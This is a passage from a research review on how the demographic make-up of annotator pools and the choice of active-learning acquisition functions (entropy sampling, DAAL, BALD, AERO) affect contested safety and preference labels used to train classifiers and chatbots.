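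The Reddit result contradicts an earlier analysis of the same comments, which found differences between demographic groups. Maurer and colleagues suggest that those differences may have disappeared because they, unlike the earlier analysis, gave each annotator a baseline. This is the third dataset in which giving annotators baselines affects the result, or could well affect it. But Maurer and colleagues' method is designed to discard weak effects, so it could miss a small average gap.

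Gaps between groups of annotators seem to be largest when the content is about one of the groups. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research by Goyal and colleagues on LGBTQ annotators and homophobic content. Political outlook can raise or lower ratings depending on the content. Maurer and colleagues describe a study by Sap and colleagues in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic and posts in African American English as more toxic. Averaged over both kinds of post, the gap between conservatives and liberals could be close to zero, even though the two groups disagree about each kind.

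Attitudes often predict labels better than demographics do. Maurer and colleagues report that attitudes played a strong role across their four datasets, and Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study of sexism and misogyny in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics. This is not very surprising, since saying in a questionnaire that hate speech is a serious problem is close to saying how one will label it. Such a question explains little about why people differ, but it is easy to ask and more useful than a question about age.

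Annotators' experience of online toxicity is a less reliable guide to their labels. In Li and colleagues' data, people with more of this experience rated prompts as more harmful. Homan and colleagues cite a much larger study by Kumar and colleagues, with 17,280 annotators, in which people who often saw others being targeted were less likely to call a post toxic. The questions in the two studies were not identical, and being targeted may affect people differently from seeing others targeted. Still, a developer could not safely assume that the effect would have the same direction in a different task.

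### Are the gaps larger on contested items?

Two groups of annotators can differ more in how they label contested items. If a pool of two equal-sized groups labels a reply unsafe 95% of the time, the groups can differ by at most 10 points (100% against 90%). If the pool's rate is 50%, they can differ by as much as 100 points. The gap is also larger near an even split when one group is stricter by the same odds ratio on every item. With an odds ratio of 2, the stricter group's rate is 4% when the other group's is 2%, and 67% when the other group's is 50%.

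Uncertainty sampling will tend to select items with larger percentage-point gaps between groups, even if one group is just slightly stricter about everything. Larger gaps alone would therefore not show that these items touch on the groups' values. An odds ratio between the groups that rises on contested items would be better evidence.

Homan and colleagues checked whether group differences grew with the severity of a conversation, as judged by experts, which comes fairly close to testing whether they grow on contested items. Between benign and extreme conversations, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" label rose from 20% to 53% for Indigenous women, but by only 11 percentage points for White women. The difference was statistically clear only for Indigenous annotators, and there were ten of them. For Black annotators, the estimate was very close to no difference, with a fairly narrow interval.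 Severe conversations also aren't necessarily contested, since people may agree that an extreme reply is unsafe.

Orlikowski and colleagues did sort texts by disagreement, splitting each task's texts at the median entropy of their labels. They then compared the predicted and actual distributions of labels. Information about annotators improved the predictions mostly on the texts that people disagreed about, and annotators' ID numbers helped more than their demographics. So who labels a text matters most when people disagree about it. It is less clear whether demographic groups also matter more for these texts, because the test used annotators who were also in the training data, and rare combinations of traits could again have identified individual annotators.

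The PluriHarms prompts were chosen to divide people, but even on these prompts, annotators' traits explained little of how they labeled them. There was no matching set of undisputed prompts, so we can't compare this result with one for ordinary items. Groups can differ widely on a single item. For example, 70% of Black annotators and 36% of White annotators called a DICES conversation about lynching unsafe, but one chosen example cannot establish a pattern.

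The experiment with repeated labels suggests that annotators' backgrounds explain at most a fifth of the disagreement over offensive posts. That is the share that came from stable differences between annotators, and a person's age and race don't change in two weeks. If background explains only 4% of those stable differences, as it did for sexist tweets, it accounts for less than 1% of the disagreement. The share is probably higher for safety judgements, where the group differences were larger.

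### What holds for which task

The evidence supports real group differences in how annotators judge the safety of chatbot conversations, especially by age and between South Asian, East Asian and White annotators. Country could explain some of the South Asian difference. If a developer moves labelling of the safety classifier's queue from one country to another, the share of "unsafe" labels will probably change, even though any one annotator's label would be hard to predict.

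For offensive and hateful language, average differences between demographic groups are small or absent once the analysis gives each annotator their own baseline. There is better evidence that groups differ on particular content, especially content about their own group, and that labels differ with annotators' attitudes. A pool of annotators can therefore look balanced on average ratings and still be skewed on jokes about one religion. Annotators differ considerably in how they label sexism, but their recorded traits explain almost none of that variation. For politeness, intimacy and sentiment, traits did not help predict new annotators' labels, which is compatible with modest differences between groups but gives no reason to expect large ones.

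Background would most plausibly matter on openly moral and political questions, but these studies provide the least evidence about them. In most of the studies, annotators applied a concept such as "unsafe", "harmful" or "offensive" rather than judging whether hitting a dog is acceptable or whether a tax is fair. The study of election posts came closest to covering such questions, with 34 annotators.

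## How the make-up of the annotator pool decides contested labels

The label on a contested reply can depend on chance, because three annotators may happen to vote differently from the next three. It can also depend on the make-up of the pool. If one group is overrepresented, the labels lean in a predictable direction, however many annotators the developer asks.

### Pool share, population share and group gap

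Suppose everyone belongs to group A or group B, and that a share *a* of group A and a share *b* of group B would mark a given reply unsafe. Group A makes up a share *s* of the annotator pool and a share *t* of the target population, meaning the people whose judgement the developer wants the labels to reflect. The expected share of "unsafe" labels is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b* in the pool and *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b* in the population. The difference between them is

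error = (*s* − *t*)(*a* − *b*).

The error is the pool's imbalance multiplied by the gap between the groups, so it is zero if either is zero. The gap is zero for the soup recipe, which both groups call safe, and for a joke that half of each group calls unsafe. The joke is as contested as an item can be, but changing the mix of A and B does not change its expected label share. Contested items are therefore not all sensitive to the mix of these two groups, though they may be sensitive to the pool's make-up in other ways. For example, women and men may call a joke unsafe at the same rate while believers and non-believers do so at different rates.

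With more than two groups, the error is the sum of each group's imbalance multiplied by its share of "unsafe" labels. The formula assumes that annotators answer like other members of their group. For example, if older crowd workers spend more time online than most older people, their labels may differ from those of their age group even when the pool has the right number of older workers.

An annotator pool is biased only relative to a target population. A pool that is 80% group A has no composition error if the target population is also 80% group A.

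### One conversation, two pools

Homan and colleagues open their paper with the conversation about lynching that 36% of White and 70% of Black annotators called unsafe. In it, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 annotators, 61 said "unsafe", 35 said "safe" and the rest were unsure.

A pool that is 80% White and 20% Black would be expected to give 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 70%, or 43% "unsafe". An evenly divided pool would give 53%. The majority flips when the pool is about 41% Black, because 0.36 + 0.34 × 0.41 is roughly 0.5. (This counts "unsure" as a vote against "unsafe".)

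Other traits matter less for this conversation. Women called it unsafe 61% of the time and men 55%, so moving from an even pool to one that is 80% women would raise the share of "unsafe" labels by only about two points. A developer who balanced the pool by gender alone would not remove most of the possible error.

These figures come from only 25 White and 23 Black annotators. The 34-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 60 points. The estimate runs from 27% to 58% for the 80–20 pool and from 40% to 66% for the even pool, so the majority in either pool could go the other way. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration from the 350 that these annotators judged. If Black and White annotators did not differ, about 2% of evenly split conversations would still show a gap this large by chance.

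Even if the gap is real, race only weakly predicts any one person's label. In an evenly divided pool, the variance between the groups is (0.34/2)², or 0.029. The total variance of a yes-or-no label that is "unsafe" 53% of the time is 0.53 × 0.47, or 0.249. Race therefore explains about 12% of the variance, and the other 88% is variation among people of the same race. But individual differences tend to cancel out when many people vote, while the difference between the groups does not.

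Demographics can predict individual labels poorly and still change the majority label. Even when the gap between two groups is only 20 points, changing an even pool to an 80–20 pool moves the label share by 6 points. Group membership explains only about 4% of the variance in individual labels in that case.

### More annotators from the same pool

If the target population is half White and half Black but the pool is 80% White, the composition error for the lynching conversation is (0.8 − 0.5) × (0.36 − 0.70), or about −10 points. Hiring more annotators from the same pool reduces the random error but not the composition error.

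| Annotators | Random error (standard error, points) | Composition error of the 80–20 pool (points) | Chance of an "unsafe" majority, 80–20 pool | Chance of an "unsafe" majority, even pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | −10 | 39% | 54% |
| 11 | 15 | −10 | 31% | 58% |
| 101 | 5 | −10 | 7% | 73% |
| 1,001 | 2 | −10 | under 0.1% | 97% |

With three annotators, the label depends mostly on who happens to be drawn, and the make-up of the pool changes the chance of an "unsafe" label by 15 percentage points. With 1,001 annotators, the two pools almost always produce opposite labels. A developer who responds to disagreement by buying more labels from an unbalanced pool gets a precise but wrong estimate of the share of people who would label the item "unsafe".

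Close votes like this one are common in some data. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, collected 40 judgements on each of 990 chatbot conversations. On about a quarter of them, "safe" and "unsafe" each received between 15 and 25 votes. Using only the usual three to five annotators can easily hide such a split. If 15 of 40 people call a conversation unsafe, a panel of three will return an "unsafe" majority about 32% of the time.

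### What uncertainty sampling adds

If 10% of a chatbot's replies have a group gap of 40 points and the other 90% have a gap of 2 points, the average gap is 5.8 points (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 2). If uncertainty sampling raises the share of the divisive replies to 60%, the average gap among the selected replies is 24.8 points. The same unbalanced pool then causes about four times as much error per label. For a pool that is 30 points out of balance, the average error rises from 1.7 to 7.4 points.

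The 60% is an assumption. Evidence on how well model uncertainty finds contested items suggests a figure nearer 25%, which would give an average gap of 0.115, about twice the original. If, in addition, half of the contested replies divide both groups the same way, the average gap rises only from 0.039 to 0.068. Uncertainty sampling still increases the effect of the pool's make-up, but by a factor of two or less.

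For a majority label to flip, the composition error must also be larger than the population's distance from an even split. An error of 10 points towards "safe" flips only replies that between 50% and 60% of the population would call unsafe. If the share who would call a reply unsafe is spread evenly between 20% and 80% across contested replies, the error flips one in six of them. Uncertainty sampling favours close votes, so the range among selected replies may be narrower. If it were 35% to 65%, the same error would flip one in three.

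The running estimate assumed that a different pool would flip half of the labels in value disputes. Half is about right for replacing one annotator with another on an evenly split reply, since two people then disagree half the time. It is too high for changing the mix of a large panel. If one in six of the disputed labels flips instead, the share of purchased labels that depend on who is in the pool falls from about 6% to 2%. If one in three flips, the share is about 4%. Both figures generously assume that every value dispute has a gap as large as the one in the lynching conversation.

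An unbalanced pool also affects which replies the classifier selects for labeling. Suppose 10% of White and 90% of Black annotators would mark a reply unsafe. An evenly split pool would mark it unsafe 50% of the time, but a pool that is 80% White and 20% Black would do so only 26% of the time. A classifier trained on the second pool's labels will be more uncertain about a reply that 40% of each group calls unsafe, and will query that one first. The reply that divides the two groups more looks fairly settled because Black annotators cast few of the votes. *ACTOR* (2023), an active learning method that models each annotator separately, leaves open whether uncertainty learned from one pool of people matches the disagreements of another.

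### Experiments that change who gives the feedback

The formula describes only labels, so whether a trained model also changes has to be tested. The most direct evidence comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies as less toxic than women did, while conservative and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did.

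Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned separate models on each group's ratings, using DPO and equal numbers of ratings per group. They repeated this with seven base models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

| Groups compared | Quality scored | Average difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
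| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The paper describes these effects as differences of roughly three to five percentage points. All three were statistically significant, but the tests pool results over seven models trained on data from the same participants. They therefore show that the effect doesn't depend on the choice of base model, but not how much it would change with another sample of women and men. People within each group also disagreed a great deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity, so the choice of participants matters more.

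The comparison is also extreme because each model learned from one group's ratings alone. If the effect is proportional to the group's share of the ratings, moving from an even pool to an 80–20 pool would change emotional awareness by about 0.015. How disagreement was handled made a bigger difference. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on majority votes. A developer who balances the pool and then takes a majority vote may therefore lose more from the vote than they gained from the balancing, at least as measured by GPT-4o-mini's scores. Those scores are also a limitation, because a model that GPT-4o-mini scores as less emotionally aware may still suit the group whose ratings trained it.

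In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) trained separate toxicity classifiers on labels from African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators and a control pool. The control model did worse on comments containing words such as "gay", "queer" and "muslim". The LGBTQ model sometimes matched Google's much larger Perspective system on tests involving identity, despite having less training data.

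Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, changed the mix of annotators without collecting new labels. Their system predicts how each annotator in a dataset would judge a new comment, then takes a verdict from 12 simulated jurors. The original dataset amounted to a jury that was 74% White. Online moderators designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-White members, and these juries changed 14% of the classifications. Not all of this change is due to the juries' composition, because the comparison was with a standard classifier, and the jury system predicted average labels better than that classifier even when the annotators were the same.

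The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. In the lynching conversation, a jury of ten White and two Black members would be expected to give 42% "unsafe". Replacing three White members with Black ones would be enough to reverse the verdict.

The make-up of the annotator pool can also affect which chatbot is chosen. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models, often about values or controversies, and rated the replies. The researchers let different samples of participants choose a favourite model and measured how much everyone else liked it. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a poorly liked model. Samples from a single group, such as men, tended to choose models that left people outside the group worse off.

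Contrary to the usual case for representative samples, a sample of 100 White people in their American data picked models that the whole population liked better on average than those picked by a representative 100. Non-White participants, however, were worse off. The average over a population can therefore improve while a minority loses, and a developer who checks only the average won't notice.

### Differences that demographics miss

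The groups in the formula don't have to be demographic. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing people at random would also flip some close votes, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency was biased in one direction. Consistent and inconsistent annotators are therefore two groups whose average ratings differ, and a pool that matches the census can still have too many of one group.

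Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotators have no real opinion on an unfamiliar value question and answer only because the task requires it. In that case, recruiting annotators from a better balance of backgrounds would not make the labels reflect anyone's values. Their argument is strongest for inconsistent answers, and they acknowledge that consistent answers do not prove a shared understanding. One annotator may consistently read "helpful" as "informative" while another reads it as "emotionally supportive".

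A diverse pool also needs candidate replies that differ on the contested value. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used prompts and replies from the PRISM data, with a language model choosing the reply that better fitted a particular value. Standard training methods still struggled to learn the value because the candidate replies were too alike. If both replies to a question about abortion take the same cautious line, people with opposed views may choose between them on style. The difference between the groups' choices is then close to zero, and changing the pool has little effect on the labels.

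Studies of finished reward models give less direct evidence. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the answers that seven open reward models scored highly with the answers of 60 demographic groups in American opinion surveys. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models (average rank correlation 0.67). The models matched Southerners and people with less formal education best. Telling a model to answer as a member of a given group barely improved its match with that group.

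The study didn't vary the annotators, so it can't show that they caused this shared ranking. The models could share it because they share pretraining data. The method may also favour some groups. It turns reward scores into a spread of opinion, so a model whose scores hardly differ gets a nearly even spread, which matches divided groups best and groups with strong, uniform views worst. Consistent with this, Elle found that people with more extreme political ideologies matched the models poorly. Most of the data also dates from 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

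### The missing direct test

Researchers could test the full argument directly by training two classifiers with uncertainty sampling, one on labels from a balanced annotator pool and the other on labels from an unbalanced one, and then repeating both runs with randomly selected items. If the argument is right, the two classifiers should differ more under uncertainty sampling than under random selection. No published study appears to have done this, so the claim that uncertainty sampling increases the pool's influence is an inference from separate findings about selection, group gaps and training.

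Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, come closest to uncertainty sampling on contested value questions. They asked annotators whether a moderator should treat two similar comments about different groups, such as two religions, alike. From 6,902 previously labelled pairs, they picked 1,500 with especially high disagreement and gave them to 1,000 new annotators. They selected the pairs by human disagreement, whereas uncertainty sampling would use a model's uncertainty.

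The contested pairs turned out to be poor training data by themselves. Classifiers trained on them did not clearly beat chance, so the researchers added the rest of the older pairs. They then trained separate classifiers on labels from different groups. The classifiers' accuracy differed significantly by the gender, race and age of the annotators, but a group's own classifier usually had no advantage in predicting that group. For non-White annotators, the classifier trained on non-White labels had a balanced accuracy of 55.6%, against 58.4% for the one trained on White labels. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.)

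This result fits poorly with the simple account that each group's model takes on that group's values. The groups supplied different amounts of data, which may explain part of the result. The labels also recorded what annotators thought the average American would say, because the older data had few personal opinions. People from different groups may well differ less about that than about their own views.

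Research on active learning has mostly avoided the question. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a method for a single annotator and leaves multiple annotators to future work. In its test with real crowd labels, active selection did not beat random selection for any of the methods compared. According to Liu and colleagues, most models that include several annotators let them differ in rationality, meaning how reliably they choose the better option. Such a model cannot represent two groups that reliably want different things. Melikidze and colleagues warn that their active learning system could amplify annotators' biases, but they do not measure this effect.

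### Quotas and weights

Survey researchers have long had to estimate a population's opinions from an unbalanced sample. One of their tools is the quota, which reserves a fixed number of places for each group during recruitment. The British and American samples in PRISM used quotas for age, ethnicity and gender based on census data, but some imbalance remained. The recruitment platform offered quota sampling only in those two countries and required at least 300 people per sample.

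A quota fixes a group's share of the pool, but the group may still have very few members in it. A group that makes up 5% of the population gets 15 places in a pool of 300. If its members are evenly split on a reply, the estimate of their opinion has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Groups defined by a combination of traits are even smaller. The data that Lerner and colleagues used contained only five non-White Republican women aged 38 or over.

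Weighting corrects an unbalanced pool after labelling by giving each annotator a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies this to training data. In its example, type A annotators make up two-thirds of the pool but half of the population, so their weight is 0.5/0.667, or 0.75. Type B annotators get 0.5/0.333, or 1.5. Because B's weight is twice A's, the method adds one copy of every B label.

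They tested it on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators, making type B more likely than type A to find a tweet offensive. As the gap between the types grew, classifiers trained on unbalanced pools predicted label shares less accurately. Copying the B labels removed almost all of the error. The classifiers' F1 scores hardly differed between pools, so a developer who looked only at right and wrong classifications would have missed the problem.

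For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, weighting did not help overall, but it did help on tweets that 40% to 60% of the original annotators had called hateful. This result is encouraging for uncertainty sampling, which tends to select such items. But in the simulation, the two types differed by design and the researchers knew who belonged to which. With real annotators, weights reduce the error only if the recorded traits are related to the labels. The developer also needs reliable population figures and honest answers from annotators about their backgrounds.

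Even when all of this holds, weighting a small group makes the estimate noisier. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the population but only 5 of 100 annotators. Each member gets a weight of 6, so one careless answer counts six times. On an evenly split reply, the standard error of the label share rises from 5 points to 7.6, as if the developer had hired 43 annotators instead of 100. Without weights, the label share is off by a quarter of the gap between the group's share and everyone else's. Weighting therefore makes the estimate more accurate if that gap is larger than about 23 points, and less accurate otherwise.

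Most labelled replies have far fewer than 100 annotators. If the pool is 20% Black, about half of all three-person panels contain no Black annotator, and weighting the labels can't supply the missing opinions. A classifier can partly make up for this by learning from Black annotators' labels on similar replies, if those labels exist and the classifier detects the similarity.

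## Acquisition functions that separate ignorance from disagreement

Quotas and weights change who labels the contested items. A developer can also change how many of those items go to annotators by scoring items on something other than the model's total uncertainty. A better acquisition function would pick the reply with the unfamiliar street name, because the classifier can learn from labels what the name means. It would skip the joke about a religion once the classifier correctly predicts that people are evenly split on it.

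### Comparing the model's uncertainty with people's

In *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023) ran an early test of this idea. They simulated active learning on two datasets whose items already had several labels, and each request for a label returned one of the existing ones at random. One dataset contained social media posts that people had rated on five-point scales for attributes called Dehumanize, Respect and Genocide, and the other contained Wikipedia comments rated for toxicity.

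The classifier had to predict the full spread of people's ratings. Baumler and colleagues measured its error by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the predicted spread p and the actual spread q with their average m, and is zero when p and q match:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pₖ log(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log(qₖ/mₖ).

Ordinary entropy sampling did better than random selection on Genocide, where two annotators disagree 37% of the time, but clearly worse on Dehumanize, where they disagree 69% of the time. Baumler and colleagues say this is probably because entropy sampling is meant to push the classifier's entropy towards zero, which is the wrong target for a post that people disagree about.

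Their alternative, Disagreement Aware Active Learning (DAAL), works like this:

1. Pick a small random set of items, such as 100, and buy several labels for each.
2. Use these labels to train an entropy predictor, a model that estimates from the text how much annotators will disagree about an item.
3. Train the classifier on the same labels.
4. Buy one label for the item x with the largest |H(x) − h(x)|, where H(x) is the classifier's predictive entropy and h(x) is the predicted entropy of people's labels.
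5. Retrain the classifier and return to step 4 until the budget runs out. (In the experiments, retraining happened after every ten labels.)

If H(x) is much larger than h(x), the classifier is unsure about an item that people probably agree on, and one label will often settle it. If h(x) is much larger than H(x), the classifier is too confident about an item that people dispute, and correcting this may take several labels. Early in training, DAAL mostly selected items that people were likely to agree on. Later it shifted to items on which the classifier was overconfident. On the toxicity task, about two-thirds of the labels in the second half of training went to items that already had one.

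The table shows how many labels the other two methods needed to match DAAL, as a multiple of DAAL's label count, with each method collecting one label at a time. "Over" means the run ended before the method matched DAAL.

| Task | Chance that two annotators disagree | Random selection | Entropy sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanize | 69% | 1.80 | over 2.32 |
| Respect | 52% | 1.25 | over 1.47 |
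| Genocide | 37% | over 1.25 | over 1.28 |
| Toxicity, 10 labels available per item | 52% | over 1.20 | over 1.32 |
| Toxicity, 5 labels available per item | 52% | over 1.25 | over 1.36 |

On Dehumanize, DAAL needed about 566 labels and random selection needed 1,022. About 300 of DAAL's labels were for the entropy predictor, so more than half of its labels went to a random sample. DAAL did worse only on toxicity, where it needed 4% to 11% more labels than a version of entropy sampling that collects all of an item's labels at once.

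On average, the best competitor on each task needs at least 1.23 times as many labels as DAAL, so DAAL saves about 19%. The 24% in the abstract apparently counts the extra labels the competitors needed. Much of the advantage comes from one task, Dehumanize, without which the average ratio falls to 1.09.

The level of disagreement can't fully explain why entropy sampling fails. People disagree equally often on Respect and toxicity, but when all of an item's labels were collected in one batch, entropy sampling needed more than twice as many labels as random selection on Respect and a third fewer on toxicity. Gruber and colleagues conclude from the general argument that classic entropy sampling is unsuitable wherever annotators' labels legitimately vary, but these results suggest only that it becomes unreliable there.

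### What the entropy predictor can get wrong

DAAL depends on its estimate of human disagreement, and a few labels per item give a poor estimate. Suppose 60% of people would call the joke unsafe, which is 0.97 bits of entropy. Three annotators will be unanimous 28% of the time, giving a measured entropy of zero, and will otherwise split two to one, giving 0.92 bits. The measured entropy therefore averages 0.66 bits with three annotators, and 0.80 with five. An entropy predictor trained on panels of three would underestimate how much the joke divides people, and DAAL would keep requesting labels for it even after the classifier predicted the split correctly. Baumler and colleagues found that the predictor improved with more labels per item, and they suggest five as a reasonable maximum.

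The predictor also learns only how much its own annotators disagree. In the part of the hate speech data used here, 67.9% of the annotators were cisgender, straight and white, while 0.4% of the posts targeted people of that description. If annotators are too similar to disagree about a slur, the predictor will treat it as uncontested. The creators of both datasets had already checked the labels for quality, so the simulation contained fewer careless errors than a live project would. A predictor trained on unchecked labels would count such errors as disagreement.

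*ACTOR* later replaced DAAL's single prediction with a separate output for each annotator, so that disagreement between the outputs can guide selection. Gruber and colleagues list DAAL's approach as one option for active learning when labels vary.

### Ranking by reducible uncertainty alone

DAAL learns about human disagreement from human labels. An older approach tries to infer it from a set of models. Houlsby and colleagues called their acquisition function BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, meaning disagreement between plausible models and not between annotators. An item's BALD score is the reducible part of its entropy:

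BALD(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ).

The table compares the three acquisition functions on four replies, using invented numbers. It assumes that DAAL's entropy predictor is exactly right. All scores are in bits.

| Reply | Annotators choosing "unsafe" | Plausible models' predictions | Predictive entropy | BALD | DAAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about a religion | 50% | all 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
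| Unfamiliar street name | 95% | half 0.95, half 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ways to discipline a dog | 50% | all 0.02 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Recipe for lentil soup | 2% | all 0.02 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

Both BALD and DAAL remove the joke from the queue and keep the street name. They differ on the advice about dogs, which every model classifies as safe but people disagree about. DAAL ranks it first, while BALD gives it the same score as the soup.

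BALD can still select some contested items. If half of the plausible models predict that 50% of annotators will call a joke unsafe and the other half predict 80%, the joke's BALD score is 0.07 bits. More labels would show which figure is right. But the street name scores ten times as much, so a developer with a limited budget may never have the joke labeled.

Hofman and colleagues found that selecting items with a different measure of reducible uncertainty worked better than BALD in tests on handwritten digits and medical images. Their measure is based on zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top label is right, so it is zero whenever all plausible models favour the same label, even if their probabilities differ. The measure suits a developer who wants hard labels. It is a poor choice for learning how far people disagree, because a prediction of 55% "unsafe" has the same top label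 as a prediction of 95%, although the first describes a contested reply and the second describes one that almost everybody rejects.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) raises another objection to BALD: it measures how much a label would reveal about the model's parameters, whether or not that helps with the inputs the model will face in use. The paper argues that an acquisition function should take those inputs into account. If the chatbot's users almost never mention drugs, learning the street name helps little, even if the item's BALD score is high.

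### The collapse on emotion labels

BALD did very badly in one recent test on a subjective task. Inoshita and Ueno measured uncertainty on GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments, and also used it for active learning. They ran each acquisition function three times, adding 500 labels in each of 20 rounds.

| Acquisition function | Final accuracy in the three runs |
|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.461, 0.457, 0.457 |
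| Random selection | 0.456, 0.453, 0.454 |
| BALD | 0.297, 0.084, 0.201 |

Inoshita and Ueno blame rare emotions and a lack of variety within each batch. The street name illustrates the second cause. If 20 labels settle what it means, a developer who retrains after every label will stop buying them at about 20. A developer who picks 500 replies at a time may find that all of them contain the street name, because such replies all score highly until the next retraining. A variant called BatchBALD addresses this by choosing a varied batch, but Inoshita and Ueno have not yet tried it here.

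Neither cause fully explains the collapse. Entropy sampling used batches of the same size without trouble. The five rarest emotions (grief, pride, relief, nervousness and embarrassment) have only 808 labels between them in the training set, so they could make up at most 8% of the 10,000 comments selected for labeling in a run. BALD must also have selected many other unhelpful comments.

A poor estimate of how much of the uncertainty was reducible may have contributed. On the 28% of validation comments where the first annotators had disagreed and the dataset's creators had asked for more labels, the method that supplied the BALD scores matched people's labels less well than a plain ensemble did, and gave almost no probability to emotions that only a minority had chosen.

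The runs show that a developer who switches from entropy to BALD can lose much more than the labels used on contested items. They covered only one dataset and one way of generating plausible models, so they don't show that BALD fails on contested items in general. Accuracy against the majority label also doesn't measure whether BALD avoided the comments that divide people. Entropy sampling beat random selection by less than half a percentage point on average, so skipping active learning would have lost little on this task.

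For language models, the estimates may be even worse. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025), which reported the near-chance results on ambiguous data mentioned earlier, found that the same estimators work well on questions with a single answer, which is what most benchmarks contain. Researchers usually measure a question's ambiguity by how much a model's answers vary, but *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) identifies one problem with this, which is that answers also vary when the model doesn't know the subject. The paper instead generates possible readings of the question and measures how much those differ. This method's average AUROC for detecting ambiguity was still only 63%, where guessing gives 50%. It also wouldn't detect a value dispute over a clear question such as "Is it acceptable to hit a dog?", which has one obvious reading even though people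 disagree about the answer.

### A committee with a filter

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, combine a committee and a filter in a system for training chatbots. The committee is a reward model with 20 separate outputs, or "heads". In each round:

1. The chatbot writes 20 replies to each of 128 prompts.
2. Each head votes for the reply it scores highest, and the system computes each prompt's vote entropy.
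3. A statistical rule splits the prompts into a high-disagreement group and a low-disagreement group, choosing the cut-off that best separates their vote entropies.
4. For a high-disagreement prompt, an annotator compares two replies. One is the favourite of a randomly chosen head, and the other is the reply whose score relative to that favourite varies most across heads.
5. For a low-disagreement prompt, the committee itself labels the pair on which its average prediction is most confident.
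6. The chatbot trains on both sets of labels using DPO. The reward model trains only on the annotators' labels, so that it doesn't learn from its own mistakes.

Before choosing a pair in step 4 or step 5, the system discards every pair whose average entropy across the heads is above 0.6. Singhal and colleagues use natural logarithms, so an even split has an entropy of 0.693, not 1. The table shows what the threshold does when all heads make the same prediction. The second column gives the difference in reward for each split under the Bradley–Terry formula.

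| Predicted split | Lead in reward | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | 0.69 | dropped |
| 60–40 | 0.41 | 0.67 | dropped |
| 70–30 | 0.85 | 0.61 | dropped |
| 75–25 | 1.10 | 0.56 | kept |
| 90–10 | 2.20 | 0.33 | kept |

The cut-off is about 71–29, so a pair stays in the training data even if a quarter of people would object to the winner. Singhal and colleagues describe the discarded pairs as "intrinsically ambiguous", but the filter removes only predicted near-ties, and many contested pairs aren't near-ties.

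It may even remove the wrong pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the average reward gaps given earlier for HelpSteer2 (0.86 on ties and 1.22 on diverging preferences) into splits of about 70–30 and 77–23. AERO's threshold would drop the typical tie and keep the typical diverging preference. This is only a rough guide, because a different reward model may use a different scale and individual pairs vary widely around the averages.

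### What AERO achieved

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with SEA, an earlier method that also uses a committee, and with online DPO, which requests a label for every prompt. The table gives each chatbot's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with the number of labels requested in brackets.

| Starting model | AERO | SEA | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
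| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.3% (31,500) | 14.2% (45,300) | 12.9% (64,000) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.7% (27,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 8.8% (64,000) |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.4% (18,300) | 44.4% (27,300) | 40.5% (38,400) |

AERO matched or slightly beat SEA with about a third fewer labels. The evidence for the gain over online DPO is mixed, because a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, did not clearly separate the two 8-billion-parameter chatbots from each other or from the starting model.

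Most of the saving came from choosing the right prompts. When Singhal and colleagues sent randomly chosen prompts for labelling at the same rate, the chatbot did worse in all three runs. Oh and colleagues, by contrast, found that active selection barely beats random selection in online DPO, though their method used a single model's entropy rather than a committee. AERO also takes less compute than their method. On the smaller Llama model, it took about 160 GPU hours over three runs, compared with 67 for online DPO, but used 110,000 fewer labels. The extra GPU time is worthwhile if people supply the labels.

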